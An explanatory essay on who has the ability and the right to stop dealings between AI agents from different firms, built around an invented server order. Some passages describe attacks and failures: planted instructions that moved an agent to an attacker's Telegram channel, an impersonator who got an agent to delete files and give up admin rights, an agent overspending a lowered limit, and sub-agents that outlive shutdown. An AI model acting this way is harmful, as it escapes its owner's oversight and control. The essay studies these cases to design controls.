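# Who can stop an interaction between AI agents that belong to different parties

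## Agents, owners and the places where they meet

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. Firms and individuals use agents to buy goods, negotiate prices, book travel and exchange data. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. As more owners use agents, agents with different owners will deal with each other more often, and a mistake by either one can bind people who never saw the exchange. Stopping an agent is fairly simple when one firm runs everything, but much harder when the agents have different owners, a third firm runs the marketplace where they meet, and part of the work has already gone to somebody else.

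*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model that does the planning. The harness is the software around it that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input; it can also pause the work at a checkpoint until a person approves. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to outside services. Together they produce a loop of planning, acting and observing. A system without that loop, such as a chatbot that answers once and waits, does not count as an agent.

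The agent's loop runs as a program that its owner can close. Closing it prevents further steps but doesn't undo those already taken, because their results are in other firms' systems, such as a booking in an airline's database or an order in a supplier's queue. The agent may also have started other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a supervisor agent that its operator shuts down while the sub-agents it launched keep running, unseen. The supervising software prevents this only if someone has built it to pass on the shutdown signal.

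### An order for twenty servers

In an invented example, a company gives its purchasing agent a budget for servers. On an online marketplace run by a third firm, the agent finds a hardware seller that also uses an agent. The two agents exchange messages and agree on 20 servers for $18,000, with delivery in a week. The seller keeps no stock, so its agent asks a warehouse firm's agent to reserve the servers. The buyer's agent then authorises the payment, and the buyer's bank approves it and sets the money aside but does not yet pay it out.

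An hour later someone at the buying company notices that the order should have been for 12 and closes the purchasing agent, but this doesn't cancel the purchase. The reservation is still in the warehouse firm's system, the approved payment is still at the bank, and the order is still on the marketplace. The seller's agent hasn't been notified of any change, so it continues arranging delivery.

Reid and colleagues use a similar server purchase to show how an agent can commit a firm to a deal that the firm did not approve. They point out that once the deal is recorded, the counterparty (the other owner in the interaction) acts on it by shipping goods, allocating stock or committing subcontractors. The warehouse firm's agent is the subcontractor here.

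Agents from different makers need common technical rules to deal with each other. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another, give it a task and follow its progress. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a price list or a stock database. Google published A2A in April 2025, and Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both since August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

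A2A's central object is the task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a recorded state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, lists three ways for an agent that assigned a task to track its progress. The agent can ask repeatedly, hold a connection open, or provide a web address where the other agent will post updates. With the web address, the first agent doesn't need to stay connected. This suits jobs that take hours, and it means the work can continue without the first agent monitoring it.

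### Who could press a stop

AI agents cannot be held accountable for what they do, because they are not legal entities. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when, for example, a lawsuit requires it.

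Identity matters because anyone who demands that an interaction stop must know whom to contact. When an agent logs in to a bank or a shop under its user's account, the service can contact the account holder, though it may know some holders only by a pseudonym. In 2025, Chan and colleagues knew of no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other.

In the server order, quite a few parties have their hands on something that they could switch off:

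| Party | In the server order | What it controls directly |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The company that wants the servers | Its own agent, with the agent's budget and access rights |
| Seller | The hardware firm | Its own agent, and whether the goods leave |
| Platform | The marketplace; the payment network is another | Accounts, listings, and whatever passes through its systems |
| Model provider | The company whose model plans for one of the agents | Access to the model |
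| Computing host | The cloud firm on whose machines an agent runs | The machines |
| State | Courts, regulators and police | Binding orders to any of the others within its territory |

The warehouse firm is also an owner and has the same control over its agent as the buyer and the seller have over theirs. It deals with the seller and may never have heard of the buyer.

The model provider and the computing host can each stop an agent without its owner's consent, but if they do so halfway through an order, the order stays as it was. Neither is likely to know what the parties agreed, and the same provider's model may well be planning for both the buyer and the seller. Reid and colleagues treat an owner and the vendor that runs its model as joint deployers of a single agent, so the vendor belongs to the owner's side and is not another counterparty.

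### How far an owner's reach extends

What these parties can do to one another depends on the rules that connect them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least governance that any two agents in the interaction share.

Under "singular governance", one organisation deploys every agent. For example, an insurer may use its own agents to pass a claim from intake to assessment. The insurer sets all the permissions, keeps all the logs and may order a halt anywhere in the chain. It can still lack the means to make a halt effective, as with the sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

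Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because an international framework covers both. The rules have an agreement layer, which sets out obligations, liability and how disputes are handled, and an infrastructure layer, which carries messages, checks identities and monitors traffic. The participants may write the rules together, or a single firm may set them as conditions for taking part, as marketplaces do.

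The server order is an example of this setting. Each owner controls its own agent and has no direct power over anyone else's. Any further control has to come from the shared rules. These might provide a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final, or a circuit breaker, which automatically slows or halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.

In open environments no common authority exists. An agent on the public internet may not be able to tell who owns its counterparty, or whether the counterparty is an agent at all, and Reid and colleagues advise owners to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. An owner can shut down its own agent, cap its spending and refuse to deal with others, but no central party has the standing to enforce a shutdown across everyone's deployments. States are a partial exception, since a court can give orders to a firm or host in its territory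 if somebody can identify it. Owners who operate in the open can restrict their agents to narrow jobs where failures do little harm. They can also join voluntary schemes for checking identity and reputation, which Reid and colleagues group under the name polycentric governance and consider largely immature.

A single order can involve more than one of these settings, because the rules apply separately to each pair of agents. The buyer and the seller have both accepted the marketplace's terms, but the warehouse firm may not have. If it hasn't, whatever contract it has with the seller governs their dealings, and it may owe the buyer nothing.

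An owner can also move from one setting to another without noticing. A shop that built its service agent for human customers is dealing with an independently governed agent as soon as a customer sends one. And an agent can leave the shared environment mid-conversation. If the seller's agent proposes continuing on another channel and the buyer's agent follows, the marketplace can no longer see or stop what they do there. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape and cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security firm. Its researchers planted instructions that made an agent open a new chat connection. A bot built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, then took messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

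An owner can see only part of an interaction that crosses organisations, a limit Reid and colleagues call cross-organisational opacity. The owner cannot inspect how the counterparty designed and configured its agent or what that agent is doing at the moment, and each organisation's logs and monitoring cover only its own side. A2A's designers built this opacity in. As Ghumare explains, the agent that delegates work gets a description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. There are good commercial reasons for this, since no seller wants to show a buyer the lowest price it would take. But the buyer who has just noticed the wrong quantity may see only that the task is in progress. The buyer most needs to know whether the seller's agent has already approached the warehouse, and it cannot check. This opacity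 is the default, but participants who share an identity system and sign records of what their agents did can piece together what happened, though that helps a later investigator more than it helps the buyer in the first hour.

The other loss is the power to take things back, which Reid and colleagues call cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an agent has committed its owner to something or sent data across an organisational boundary, the owner cannot reverse the step alone. "Irreversibility" is a strong word for this, because the other party can still agree to undo the step. The warehouse firm could release the servers in a second, and the seller could agree to 12 machines, but the buyer has to ask. If the answer is no, the buyer is left with the marketplace's dispute process or the courts, which are slow compared with two agents that may have closed the deal in minutes.

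A data disclosure is harder to undo than a payment. If the buyer's agent has revealed the highest price the company would pay, a refund does not remove that figure from the seller's systems.

This also limits a more hopeful point in Chan and colleagues. They distinguish infrastructure that works only when many parties adopt it, such as a common protocol or a recognised identifier for agents, from infrastructure that is useful at once even if few adopt it. The second group includes oversight layers, which let a person intervene in an agent's actions, and rollbacks, which void or undo those actions. This seems right for oversight of one's own agent. But their examples of rollbacks are changes to staff pay and to internal data management, which both happen inside one company. A buyer with a rollback tool would still need the seller's cooperation to undo the server order.

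### How much of the example already exists

Most parts of the server order have a counterpart in commercial use, though rarely with agents on both sides. The software company Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within fixed parameters. People negotiate for the suppliers, according to Reid and colleagues, who regard using agents in that role as a near-term extension of a working system.

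Something close to the warehouse leg exists in freight. HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers and handle booking and scheduling, by phone and email, for operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport. The carriers still rely largely on people.

Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia in January 2026. Holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards can use it to authorise an agent to complete purchases for them. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the transaction rather than the cardholder. Anyone who wants to treat such payments differently, for instance by holding them for longer, must first be able to identify them.

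It is harder to establish how common fully automated dealings are. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another even inside a single organisation. Agents that faced the outside world mostly did narrow jobs under strict guardrails. The report calls this a snapshot of mid-2026, and it rests on only a few consultations. The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) suggests more activity, reporting that A2A has more than 150 backing organisations and is in production use in supply chains and financial services. The foundation hosts the standard and so has an interest in promoting it. The two accounts need not conflict, because a company can use A2A among its own agents, so the number of production systems does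 not show how often strangers' agents deal with each other.

For now, stopping such an interaction partly depends on the person on the other side. A supplier's clerk who receives a message asking to hold an order can hold it, and works slowly enough for the message to arrive in time. If the supplier replaces the clerk with an agent, an owner may lose that safeguard without knowing it, and Reid and colleagues see no way to enforce disclosure of the replacement.

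## Kinds of stop and kinds of right

"Stop" can refer to at least seven different acts, and each would leave the order for 20 servers in a different position. A supplier's clerk who reads "please stop the order" can phone the buyer and ask which one is meant, but agents need the meaning settled beforehand.

An owner can refuse an interaction by having its agent turn down a proposed task before any shared work begins. An owner can also withdraw its own agent from an interaction that is under way. The withdrawn agent may keep running and, for example, buy office chairs from another seller.

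Suspension is a pause that keeps the state of the interaction so that it can resume. An interruption that doesn't keep the state is not a suspension, however short it is. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) presents a design for software that supervises a company's agents. To pause an agent, the software takes the agent's current state, a condition for resuming and, optionally, a time limit. It returns a paused state and a token that restarts the work from the same point.

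Cancellation is a request to end a running task. The agent doing the work may be unable to comply, for instance because the warehouse's lorry has already left. An owner can withdraw without anyone's help, but cancellation requires the other side to act.

Revocation takes back a credential or permission that an agent uses to act, such as the key that lets the buyer's agent authorise payments. Termination, often called a kill, permanently ends an agent's execution, whether or not its work is finished. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. If an action has already taken effect, rollback depends on compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund.

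| Kind of stop | What it acts on | Who can do it alone | Does the state survive? | What may go on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to begin | A proposed task or session | Either owner, or the platform for its own service | No shared task exists yet | The other agent can make its proposal elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | One agent's part in the interaction | That agent's owner | Yes, in the other parties' systems | The counterparty's work, subcontracts and approved payments |
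| Suspension | One agent, or the shared session | The owner for its agent; whoever runs the session for the session | Yes, by definition | Deadlines, and any work outside the paused part |
| Cancellation | A task in another agent's hands | Nobody: one side asks and the other carries it out | The record of the task usually does | Completed steps, or the whole task if the request fails |
| Revocation | A credential or permission | Whoever issued or controls it | Yes, including what the agent has learned | Anything that does not need the credential |
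| Termination | An agent's running program | Its owner or its computing host | Only what someone saved elsewhere | Sub-agents, other firms' agents and committed actions |
| Rollback | Effects already produced | The owner inside its own systems; nobody across firms | An earlier state replaces the present one | Effects that have no inverse, such as an email someone has read |

Commercial products often combine several of these. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes a "hard stop" that closes an agent's network connections, ends its running program and revokes its keys, which combines termination with revocation. If the buyer only terminates its agent, recovery software may start a new copy that can still use the payment key. If the buyer only revokes the key, the agent can keep promising the seller money that it can no longer send.

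All these stops act on the software around the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and a program with access to the account does the sending. Conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection therefore work on an agent whatever its model produces. They are available to whoever controls that program and its access, which in the server order is a different firm on each side.

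### Published schemes of intervention

Several designs go beyond an on-off switch. Tallam's has six "interruption primitives", which supervising software can apply at seven points between an agent's first plan and the final log entry:

- **Pause** holds the agent until a condition is met.
- **Escalate** sends the decision to a person or a more senior agent and waits for the answer.
- **Narrow** lets the agent continue with fewer permissions.
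- **Modify** rewrites what the agent was about to do.
- **Defer** lets the agent proceed only if a condition comes true before a deadline.
- **Rollback** returns the agent to a saved checkpoint and runs compensating actions.

Tallam thinks the first of the seven points, when the agent forms its plan, is the most powerful, because supervision there comes earliest, reveals the most and takes the fewest resources. The commit, when a tool call leaves the company's system, is the last point at which the software can block an action without having to compensate for it; after that, it can only roll the action back.

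Tallam argues that the six cover every decision a governance system needs, based on intervention patterns in current deployments and recent research, but does not claim a formal proof. The list does not include kill, and it represents refusal as an indefinite pause. If the only outputs are allow and pause indefinitely, and checks happen only at the commit, the design behaves exactly like an ordinary system that allows or denies requests. This equivalence holds for the company whose agent is asking, but not for the seller. A refusal frees the seller to offer the servers to another customer, while an indefinite pause leaves it holding stock for a buyer who may not return.

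In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that treats denial as one of seven separate results: allow, monitor, require evidence, escalate, pause, deny or rollback. The controller addresses approvals that go stale. In the paper's example, an insurance agent is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 and approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The controller marks the approval as stale and holds the payment for a senior reviewer.

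The same rule would help the server buyer if someone corrected the quantity from 20 to 12 before the agent committed the order. If the correction came an hour after that, the rule could only direct a recovery. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. The controller held 14 of the actions in time and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck an approval, so the replay illustrates the logic but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't measure performance in a working business.

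*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle on interruptibility, under which human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. Interventions rise from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. Matching these schemes to the seven kinds of stop shows where they overlap:

| Kind of stop | Tallam | Bhadane and colleagues | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | TechTarget |
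|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to begin | Indefinite pause | Deny | None | None |
| Withdrawal | None | None | Isolation, in effect | Isolation, in effect |
| Suspension | Pause, escalate, defer | Pause, escalate, require evidence | Pause | Session quarantine |
| Cancellation | None | None | None | None |
| Revocation | Narrow, for some permissions | Invalidation of a stale approval | None | Part of the hard stop |
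| Termination | None | None | Full termination | Hard stop |
| Rollback | Rollback | Rollback | Reverse | Rollback |

None of the schemes includes cancellation, and they include withdrawal only as isolation, which cuts an agent off from everyone and doesn't require notifying anyone. Cancellation and withdrawal both involve a counterparty, but the schemes were built for an organisation supervising its own agents. Several of their tools work differently when a second owner is involved.

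Escalation needs a higher authority, and the buyer and seller share none unless the marketplace's rules provide one. Narrowing has a similar limit. Tallam calculates an agent's authority as the permissions shared by every link in the chain of delegation that leads to it. The seller's agent gets its authority from the seller, not through the buyer's chain, so the buyer cannot restrict that agent by narrowing the permissions the buyer gave.

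Modifying a message can introduce an error. Tallam allows the supervising software to rewrite an incoming response before the agent reads it. This can mask sensitive data, but if the response is the seller's offer, a careless rewrite can leave the buyer's agent negotiating over terms the seller never sent.

Rollback raises the hardest problem. Tallam accepts that nobody can unsend an email and that a company may be unable to reverse what its call did in an outside system. Even a perfect checkpoint returns only the buyer's agent to its state before the deal, while the seller's agent still has the deal on record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* comes closest to dealing with this. It makes whoever controls the execution environment (the deployer, the platform or both) responsible for reverting an agent's effects there. In the server order, that would cover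 the marketplace's records. It would not cover the reservation, because neither the deployer nor the platform controls the warehouse firm's database.

### Four meanings of "a right to stop"

A stop right is a party's recognised entitlement to cause one of these stops, as distinct from its technical ability to do so. The word "right" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the widely accepted analysis by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who identified four basic elements of legal rights.

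A party has a **liberty**, which Hohfeld called a privilege, to do something if and only if it has no duty not to do it. The buyer has a liberty to withdraw its agent if it owes nobody a duty to keep the agent in the session. This liberty does not determine what the seller's agent must do next.

A party has a **claim** that another party do something if and only if the other owes it a duty to do so. If the buyer has a claim that the seller stop its agent, the seller wrongs the buyer by letting the agent continue.

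A **power** is the ability to change one's own or someone else's liberties, claims, powers or immunities. A ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck gives the sailor a new duty. Likewise, a buyer with a power to suspend the shared session can give notice that removes the seller's liberty to continue arranging delivery and pauses the one-week deadline.

A party has an **immunity** when someone else lacks such a power over it. If the seller is immune from the buyer's stop notices, a notice doesn't change what the seller owes or may do. Immunity always holds against a particular party, so the same seller can be immune from the buyer's notices but not from the marketplace's. It also protects only the seller's legal position. If the buyer crashes the seller's agent by flooding it with messages, the buyer hasn't used a legal power, so the seller instead needs a claim that the buyer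 not interfere.

The server order can be arranged so that any one of these exists without the others:

- *Liberty only.* The marketplace lets either owner leave whenever it likes. The buyer can go, but the session stays open, and the seller has no duty to stop.
- *Claim only.* The seller has promised to halt its agent if the agent offers goods that are unavailable. When that happens, the buyer can insist that the seller keep its promise. It can't suspend the session itself, and it may have agreed to remain until the end.
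- *Power only.* The marketplace's terms let the buyer suspend the session by giving notice, but the buyer has promised the seller not to do so in the last week of a quarter. If it gives notice anyway, the suspension takes effect and the buyer has broken its promise.
- *Immunity only.* No notice from the buyer can alter the seller's duties, yet the seller has agreed with the warehouse firm to halt at midnight. It is safe from the buyer's power and still has no liberty to carry on.

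Useful rights usually combine several elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of owning a computer, which combines a liberty to use it, a claim that others leave it alone, powers to lend or sell it, and an immunity from others giving it away. A right to suspend a session would need the power to suspend, a liberty to use that power, a claim that the other owner's agent observe the pause, and an immunity from the marketplace deleting the arrangement halfway through an order. A clause that obliges the seller to stop "on demand" grants a power, and using that power creates a claim that the seller stop. An owner that negotiates for "the right to stop" but receives only the liberty to leave gets very little, because it lacks the other three elements.

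### When ability and entitlement come apart

Perez separates what an actor can technically interrupt from what it has the authority to interrupt. Either can be present without the other.

It is fairly easy to have the ability to stop an AI agent without having the right to. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a study of kill switches, distinguishes internal switches, which change the agent itself and need privileged access, from external ones, which work through material the agent takes in, such as web pages and tool outputs. Anyone who controls that material can use an external switch. The study is about defending against malicious agents, but a seller could halt a customer's agent the same way, with a line of text on a product page. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions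 to delete its files, hand over its administrative privileges and shut itself down.

Bhadane and colleagues give an example from inside a company, where software lets a junior underwriter approve a property policy worth $8.2 million, although the rules reserve that decision for a senior colleague. They write, "An API right is not business standing." An API is the interface through which one program calls another.

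A party can also be entitled to a stop that it cannot carry out. The server buyer may have a firm contractual claim that the seller halt, but no access to the seller's machines. An owner can be in this position even with its own agent. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent, which checked its limit only once, at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI agents, distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's authority, from the technical removal of its access. In Reid and colleagues' example, the buyer had revoked the agent's authority to spend more than $10,000 but had not removed its ability to do so.

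Perez offers some evidence on whether authority or technical capacity tends to be missing. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and Perez kept 1,213 for analysis. No stop occurred in roughly 80 percent of those. Where a stop had been possible but didn't occur, cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring mostly lacked authority, meaning that someone had a practical way to intervene but nobody had a clear mandate to use it. Cases involving physical harms and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. The incidents cover AI harm in general, not only dealings between two owners' agents, and it is hard for a person or a model to judge what could have stopped an event. The split is still a reason to doubt that one remedy would serve both problems, since a better technical means of stopping an interaction won't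 help a party that has no authority to use it.

### Cases that strain the definitions

**A pause while a deadline runs.** Suppose the buyer suspends its agent on Monday to check the quantity, and the seller's offer expires on Tuesday. The agent's state is fully preserved, but the deal it was negotiating is lost. Tallam's pause has a time limit and the defer primitive has a deadline, but both belong to the supervising company and don't extend the seller's deadline. Bhadane and colleagues handle resumption better. Their controller logs an expiry as an event and rechecks every requirement before it lets the action proceed, which prevents the buyer from accepting an expired offer but doesn't renew it.

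The definition therefore has to specify what is suspended. An owner needs only control of its own agent to pause it, but suspending the interaction also requires power over its deadlines, which has to come from the other owner's agreement or from rules that bind both. Without that power, the buyer has only stopped responding, and if it doesn't resume before the deadline, the result is the same as a withdrawal.

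**An owner can shut down its own agent and leave the other party's agent waiting.** The buyer shuts down its purchasing agent while the seller's agent is waiting for a delivery address. This is a termination of one agent and, in practice, a withdrawal without notice. The seller's agent may keep waiting, with 20 servers reserved, because it can't tell whether the buyer's agent is gone or just slow to reply.

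An owner may usually kill its own software. If the software is a buyer's agent, the buyer's duties to the seller belong to the company and not to the program, so killing the program does not end them. If the company owed the seller an address before the kill, it still owes one afterwards, and an employee can send it. An owner can thus have a liberty to terminate its agent and a duty to tell the counterparty that it has done so. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the very release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators close the plant down in a set order. For an agent in the middle of a purchase, that order might be to send notice, hand over any unfinished steps and then end the program.

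If a marketplace removes a seller's agent from a session after the buyer's agent has revealed the most the buyer will pay, the block ends the agent's access. The seller can still use that figure in its next negotiation or pass it to a different agent.

TechTarget describes a kill switch that a company can use on its own coding agent after a malware attack. It blocks the agent's access to a repository, replaces the secret keys and marks the agent's stored context as invalid. The buyer cannot invalidate the seller's stored context, so stopping the interaction does not stop the seller from using what it was told. To prevent that use, the buyer needs a separate claim, such as one based on a duty of confidentiality. Without one, the seller has a liberty to use the information. Protecting the information before any stop is more dependable. Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent work with placeholders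 while a separate layer of software inserts only the real values each recipient is allowed to see.

**A model provider's cut-off can stop both sides.** According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

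If the buyer's and seller's agents had both run on Fable 5 and agreed on the server order on the morning of 12 June, neither could have planned another step until well after the delivery date. Reid and colleagues think such overlap is likely, because firms use the same few commercial providers, and an owner cannot see which model its counterparty uses unless shared rules require disclosure.

The provider's act is a revocation, since it takes back access to the model. For each agent, the effect resembles a suspension if the surrounding software has saved the agent's state, and a termination if it has not. No one has suspended the interaction itself. The delivery date still stands, and ordinary software may still send a payment that the agent scheduled earlier. The provider's contract with the buyer may well give it the power to cut off service, but not power over what the buyer owes the seller.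 If the buyer's software then switches to another company's model, the buyer's agent will return to a session in which the seller's agent does not answer, and it will be unable to tell whether the seller has withdrawn or has also lost its model.

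## Whether either party should be able to stop alone

An owner can usually withdraw its own agent without asking anyone. A unilateral stop would go further by letting one party suspend the interaction for both, even if the other owner objected. Perez defines authority to interrupt as who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. In the server order, the objector would be a seller who considers the deal sound and has already reserved 20 machines.

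### The case for a unilateral stop

One premise is that participation requires continuing consent. The buyer and the seller joined the session voluntarily, and neither has authority over the other. If the buyer could leave only with the seller's permission, the seller could keep the buyer's agent working indefinitely.

Companies often bind themselves by agreement, which is a reason not to let either party stop alone, but only for steps the parties have already agreed to. A buyer that has accepted an offer of servers for $18,000 can't cancel the debt by changing its mind, but it has no duty to let its agent go on to negotiate a maintenance plan.

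But consent by itself only justifies leaving the interaction. Pausing the seller's agent as well requires the seller's consent, which the seller can give in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something close to this, a "legal kill switch" that the parties write into their contract. An owner can revoke its own agent's credential without the other party's agreement at the time, and the counterparty's software refuses further interaction under that credential as soon as it learns of the revocation.

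Another premise is that neither side can inspect the other's agent. If the seller's agent changes the delivery terms twice in a minute, the buyer can't tell whether the cause is a clumsy update, a fault or an intruder. Perez adds that an agent can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop. If the rules required proof before a stop, the buyer would need records that only the seller has.

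A buyer who can't tell a faulty agent from a healthy one will also interrupt many healthy ones, which is a good reason to let the buyer pause the interaction but not end it alone. During the pause, the seller can send its agent's logs or someone can call, and if nothing is wrong, the order continues from where it stopped.

The last premise is that harm can happen faster than people can negotiate a stop. Two agents may close a deal in minutes, while the managers who could agree to halt it are asleep or in a meeting. Automatic containment can be much faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a claim by the chipmaker NVIDIA that its Sentry hardware design can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent trying to leave its boundary. If both agents are sound, they could also negotiate the stop themselves, as quickly as they negotiated the deal. But if one is faulty, a rule that requires both to agree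 lets it veto its own suspension.

Together, the premises support letting either party, on its own, suspend the interaction immediately and hold back steps not yet taken, but not letting it undo finished steps or end the deal permanently.

The EU's AI Act adds a practical reason for the suspension to cover both sides. According to Perez, the Act requires deployers of certain AI systems to suspend them in some circumstances, but doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. A buyer can meet such a duty by pausing its own agent, but may then lose the deal because the deadline keeps running.

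### What a stop can take from the other side

Opponents of a unilateral stop mostly worry that it would hurt honest counterparties. The buyer's agent might ask the seller's agent to work out which servers suit its software, receive a detailed configuration, and then stop the interaction before paying for the advice. A stop that cancelled debts would encourage this, but a suspension doesn't have to, because the rules can include existing debts in the state it preserves.

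A party can also use a pause to let a deadline lapse. Suppose the seller has promised to hold its price until Friday. On Thursday the market price rises, and the seller pauses the session "to check stock" until the promise has expired. Not counting paused time toward the deadline would prevent this, but the buyer could then pause on Thursday, watch the market for a week, and resume only if the old price had become a bargain. A short, fixed extension limits both tricks but may not give a buyer with a real problem enough time to solve it, and no choice of length removes that conflict entirely.

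A party that can stop alone can use that power as leverage. Suppose the seller learns that the buyer needs the machines tomorrow and threatens to pause delivery unless the buyer pays another $1,000. If the seller loses nothing by pausing, the threat is believable. Requiring both parties to agree to a stop also creates leverage. If the buyer discovers a mistake and needs the seller's agreement to halt, the seller can charge for agreeing, and the price rises with every hour the mistake continues. Because the rule about stopping determines which party can demand payment from the other, it matters how much each could extract and how easily a third party could intervene.

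The most serious objection is that the other side may lose what it has spent in reliance on the deal. The seller, for example, may have booked a lorry and paid the warehouse $400 that it can't get back. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt for the related point that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical. The seller's loss is almost nothing if the buyer stops during the first exchange of messages, but it may be large once the lorry is on the motorway. The objection therefore counts against a right to stop that stays the same throughout, but not necessarily against one that changes as the work proceeds.

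### How likely must the harm be?

A simple cost model shows how these arguments trade off. Let *p* be the probability that the interaction will cause harm if it continues, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of a stop that turns out to have been a mistake. Continuing has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, since it is a mistake only when no harm was coming. Stopping pays when

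*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 90 and *C* is 10, the right threshold for the two parties together is 10/100, or 10%. Now suppose the buyer would bear all of the harm but only 1 of the 10 lost through a mistaken stop, with the seller bearing the other 9. The buyer's own threshold would then be 1/91, or about 1.1%.

Between those two figures, the buyer gains from stops that leave the parties worse off overall. At a 5% risk, the expected cost is 4.5 for continuing and 9.5 for stopping, so the parties should continue. The buyer stops because its own share of the stopping cost is only 0.95, which is less than 4.5.

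The opposite error occurs when the harm falls on other people, for example if the order exposes the personal data of the buyer's customers. If the buyer bears only a tenth of that harm but the whole cost of a mistaken stop, its threshold for stopping rises to about 53%. At a 30% risk, the buyer lets the agents carry on because its own expected harm is 2.7 and its expected cost of stopping is 7, although the expected harm to everyone is 27.

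| What the stopping party bears | Its share of *L* | Its share of *C* | It stops when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| All of the harm, a tenth of the stopping cost | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
| A tenth of the harm, all of the stopping cost | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| A tenth of each | 9 | 1 | 10% |

The last row shows that a party can choose well without bearing the full costs, as long as it bears the same share of each.

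Requiring both parties to consent to a stop would not fix the buyer's low threshold either. When the buyer bears all of the harm, the seller still bears 9 of the stopping cost, so it has no reason to agree to a stop at any probability of harm short of certainty. The buyer would stop at 1.1% if it could act alone, but under mutual consent it would have to pay the seller to agree. It could afford the payment when the risk is high, but the two sides would have to negotiate it while the danger grew, and the case for a unilateral stop started from the lack of time to negotiate.

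The joint threshold is 10% only if a stop prevents all of the harm. If half of the harm would happen anyway, because the warehouse keeps working or the data has already leaked, the threshold rises to 18%. The model also treats *p* as known, but two owners who see different halves of an interaction will estimate it differently, and each will tend to trust its own agent more.

### The off-switch game

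Research on whether an AI agent would accept a stop began with one agent and one overseer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that works for a human but isn't sure what the human wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human may be positive or negative. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows the action's value, either lets it proceed or switches it off.

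A robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A human who always chooses correctly will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot that cares only about the human's interest therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch to the human, whose decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

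The result depends on whether use of the switch is related to the value of the action. If the switch goes off at random, waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and shutting down. In the example, waiting is worth only 1 if a fair coin replaces the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether the driving is safe.

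A designer could make an agent defer more by programming it to doubt everything it learns about its customer's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated such an agent and found that doubting more than the evidence warranted made it more willing to wait but less useful. The loss of usefulness was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### A switch in the counterparty's hands

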